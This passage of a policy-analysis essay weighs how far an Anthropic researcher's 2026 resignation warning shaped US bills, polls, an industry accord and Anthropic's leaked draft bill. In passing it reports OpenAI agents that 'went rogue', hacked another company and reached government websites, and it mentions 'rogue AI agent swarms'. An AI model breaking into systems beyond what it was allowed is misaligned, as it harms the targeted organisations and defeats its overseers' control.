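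Governments did little that can be traced to the letter. On 23 July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and a separate bill requiring a "kill switch", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The FRONTIER Act would provide a kind of pacing tool by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it grew out of a draft that its sponsors had released on 4 June. In August, the White House decided not to publish its AI framework, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026).

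The closest match to the letter came in November, when Representative Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to a roundup by Lau and colleagues that month. By then Coxon and Anthropic's chief executive had both given the same warning, so the change can't be credited to the letter alone. The letter had little influence on governments. It is more useful as evidence of staff opinion, because it makes Coxon harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee.

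### September to December 2026

The events after Coxon's post came quickly. The table sets them beside whatever evidence connects each one to him.

| Date | Event | Evidence of a link to the post |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | None, since it came first |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and posts his warning | |
| 9 September | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act | They cite the attack on Hugging Face |
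| 10 September | Senator Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | He cites the same attack |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown and other chief executives agree | Close in time, but Amodei had made similar calls before |
| 13–14 September | House Speaker Johnson warns against heavy regulation. Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" | Both were responding to that week's alarm |
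| 15 September | Axios reports that Hawley and Senator Blumenthal want a vote on their AI testing bill | They cite break-ins by AI agents |
| 19 September | Trump announces an "AI Force" | He blames Democrats for rising concern |
| 25–28 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, then shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Weak, since new break-ins came just before |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord. A Republican blocks Senator Warner's AI safety bill | Indirect |
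| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | An exit poll on AI and data centres, not on the post |
| 1 December | Senate Democrats re-elect Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI | None known |

### How much attention the post got

Coxon reached far more people than anyone who had resigned before him. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's May 2024 post drew 6.1 million views and that Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's post had 115 million views by the day after he posted it, according to Axios, and 170 million by mid-September, about 28 times Leike's total.

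Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* adds that he appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked Matt Damon about human extinction. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so view counts measure reach, not agreement.

Public opinion changed less than public attention. The blogger thezvi quotes the pollster David Shor in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Shor found that the importance of AI to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

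In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a change of up to about four points.

Other polls from those weeks found widespread worry, but a single poll can't show what caused it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico survey in which 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted to continue it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) shows that the headline's 63% includes 26% who saw only a "moderate" risk. People interviewed for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) mostly wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, and most also wanted the United States to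 develop it faster than China. Politicians could cite these answers to support almost any policy short of a ban.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the longest comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Insiders had been warning for most of that period, so they have evidently not persuaded everyone equally.

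### Separating the post from the break-ins

Coxon gave much of the credit to the summer's cyberattacks. He told an interviewer that people had already seen them and had a "latent understanding of the severity of the situation". In Huo (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, NPR's reporter was asked what was different this time, and she also pointed to the OpenAI agents that had gone rogue and hacked another company.

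Earlier episodes allow a rough comparison. Leike and Sharma issued warnings without a recent break-in, and the political response was much smaller. The break-ins alone, between July and early September, were followed by several bills and a plan to ban superintelligence, but by far less attention than came the following week. Lichtenberg writes that the reaction to the post was immediate and bipartisan. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

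This suggests that the break-ins gave legislators something to write bills about and that Coxon got many more of them to pay attention. But the comparison is based on very few cases, and Sharma's letter was so vague that it might have failed whenever it came out.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But Solender also reports that the insiders' warnings revived older bills, and that several new bipartisan efforts began in the week after insiders went public.

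Some of the change happened in private. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, said he had arranged to meet one representative, but about six came and asked basic questions, such as how much time they had. Casar, however, took up the issue after reading a book on extinction risk, before he had heard of Hugging Face or Coxon.

Lichtenberg reports that majorities turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. Someone already angry about her electricity bill may be more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. Lichtenberg also suggests there may be an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily, Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that he is right.

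Fortune reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that Coxon had offered no specific instances of negligence and that his generalities would produce "terrible policy". Her first point is fair, but her prediction has not come true so far, partly because the bills' sponsors took their specifics from the break-ins. By the four tests, the post strongly influenced public attention and the timing of some political activity, but only weakly influenced what the bills contain.

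### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. He also wanted to protect America's lead during a slowdown by controlling chip exports and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The same day, Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but did not announce similar commitments.

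Amodei published only four days after Coxon's post, but he had held this view for months. Semafor reported in February that he had said at Davos that progress was too fast, and had called for regulation to force industry leaders to slow down. Coxon may have hastened the essay, or made it easier for rival executives to agree in public, but he didn't give Amodei the idea. The promise about evaluators was the more important step, because outsiders can check whether a company keeps it.

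Coxon's warning also reached the White House. The Los Angeles Times article *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026) reports that it surprised officials, and that Trump privately feared it would jolt stock markets that depend heavily on AI companies. In public he dismissed the danger. He also rejected calls to negotiate limits on the most advanced models with China's president, Xi Jinping, although the two governments began a dialogue on AI.

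On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump considers the danger a hoax and has little reason of his own to want auditors, so public alarm probably contributed to the accord. OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that its agents had reached government websites, so it is hard to say whether Coxon or the break-ins mattered more.

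Congress passed no AI safety legislation. On the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent and Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (cited in Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Cruz was negotiating a separate AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had reached a standstill. Cruz, who had called the risk "scary as hell" three weeks earlier, said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

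### The midterms and the new Congress

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two issues, so the result doesn't distinguish voters who feared extinction from those who objected to a noisy data centre nearby. Polls before the election had found that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). People can care about an issue when a pollster mentions it and still vote mainly on others, such as prices.

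The industry's political spending is better evidence that the public mood mattered. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR News, the two largest networks of AI super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) put $50.7 million into the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept's reporter thinks they pulled back once they saw how people felt about data centres and AI. That is plausible, but Coxon can account for only part of the pullback, since the backlash against data centres began months before he resigned.

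The election mainly changed who can demand answers. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for all their subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely new Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, though some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. That plan fits the break-ins better than it fits a warning about superintelligence, but insiders would be obvious people for the caucus to consult.

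### Pressure on the company itself

Insiders can also change a company without government action. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can usually find work at a competitor. If staff think their employer is behaving badly, some may leave, others may object in public, and recruits may go elsewhere. Managers who expect this have a reason to behave better. Wiblin argues that such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it, partly because many people inside the companies already want to do the right thing.

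Insider warnings have had mixed results. The companies gave up very little when OpenAI retreated over its exit agreements and Google changed its contracts for new hires. Google conceded less when a large customer was involved. It signed its Pentagon deal without waiting for a verdict on Alex Turner's proposed safeguards, and it eventually dropped the weapons pledge it had made after the 2018 staff protest.

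On 16 October Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. A spokesperson described it to the news agency AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote in a statement that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. thezvi reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

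Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises Politico's account of how the government could stop a dangerous model:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, identifies an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The evaluator's findings go to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency may halt it independently.

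Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days, and that the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would require companies to maintain whistleblower protections, and Cimino said states could keep their own whistleblower laws.

Critics attacked the bill immediately. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

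Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to limit the executive's power, because the Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. But that does not explain why the draft would also restrict the states.

By 20 October the company had promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new text would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin replied that this still would not let a state itself halt a dangerous model.

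Public pressure therefore changed Anthropic's stated position within four days. There is little evidence that the pressure came from its own staff. The prominent critics were lawyers, writers and campaigners outside the company, and both Wiblin and thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, were still urging employees to speak up after the leak. Staff may still have influenced the change, either because managers feared a revolt or because employees complained privately. The leak itself doesn't prove that an insider objected, since several congressional offices had copies of the draft.

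Staff had little chance to object to a draft they didn't know about. If Anthropic showed employees its legislative proposals before sending them to Congress, it would be much easier to tell whether staff pressure works.

### Fading attention

Public interest in a viral post usually fades, and Congress was away for most of the weeks just after this one appeared. Attention to Leike's and Sharma's warnings also faded. No published series tracks interest in AI risk week by week from September to December, so it is unclear how far that interest has fallen.

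However, policy doesn't always need continuous attention. Most people had presumably forgotten OpenAI's exit agreements by May 2025, when Grassley introduced a bill that addressed them. He had a specific abuse, documents to prove it and an existing legal standard to borrow. Coxon gave legislators less to work from, so his influence may depend more on whether others supply the details while legislators are still interested. Shor could repeat his ranking of 39 issues in the spring to get a better idea of how long the effect lasted.

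### Help for the incumbents

A more cynical view is that extinction warnings advertise AI. *'ఏఐ భయం' ఒక బిజినెస్ మోడల్*, a Telugu opinion piece in Sakshi, argues that a company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that it is building the most important technology in history. The column also cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has said since 2023 that large firms use such talk to keep competitors from catching up. The timing of Coxon's resignation seems to fit this view, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

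The warnings seem unlikely to have been advertising. Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic equity, told Axios he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. According to the same column, the main index of chip stocks fell 5.9% on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Thezvi argues that companies wanting to spread the message would not discourage their staff from discussing it.

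The part about regulation is harder to dismiss, because a company can exploit a sincere warning. Anthropic's draft would have replaced several state rules with federal ones written by the company. Four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies' coordinated slowdown breaks antitrust law. Their complaint has some logic, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly can save money at customers' expense.

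But the incumbent labs don't all want the same rules. OpenAI's president is among the largest donors to one super PAC network, while Anthropic backs a rival one. A legislator can guard against regulatory capture by checking who gains from each clause, which works whether or not the person who raised the alarm was sincere.

### Promises in place of laws

The companies' voluntary promises may also have reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate. Trump and the six companies signed their accord on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, and any senator who dislikes regulation can now say that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

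The timing suggests that something other than the accord stopped legislation in September. Johnson had signalled on 13 September that the House would not act before the election, and Everett and Gold reported the Senate stalemate early on 29 September, before the signing. Democrats have kept working on binding rules since then. Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

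The promises have also had some practical effect. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models within days of a break-in, far faster than Congress could have ordered it to, but it can also decide when to start again. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A developer that ignores it risks only embarrassment, whereas in California a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million.
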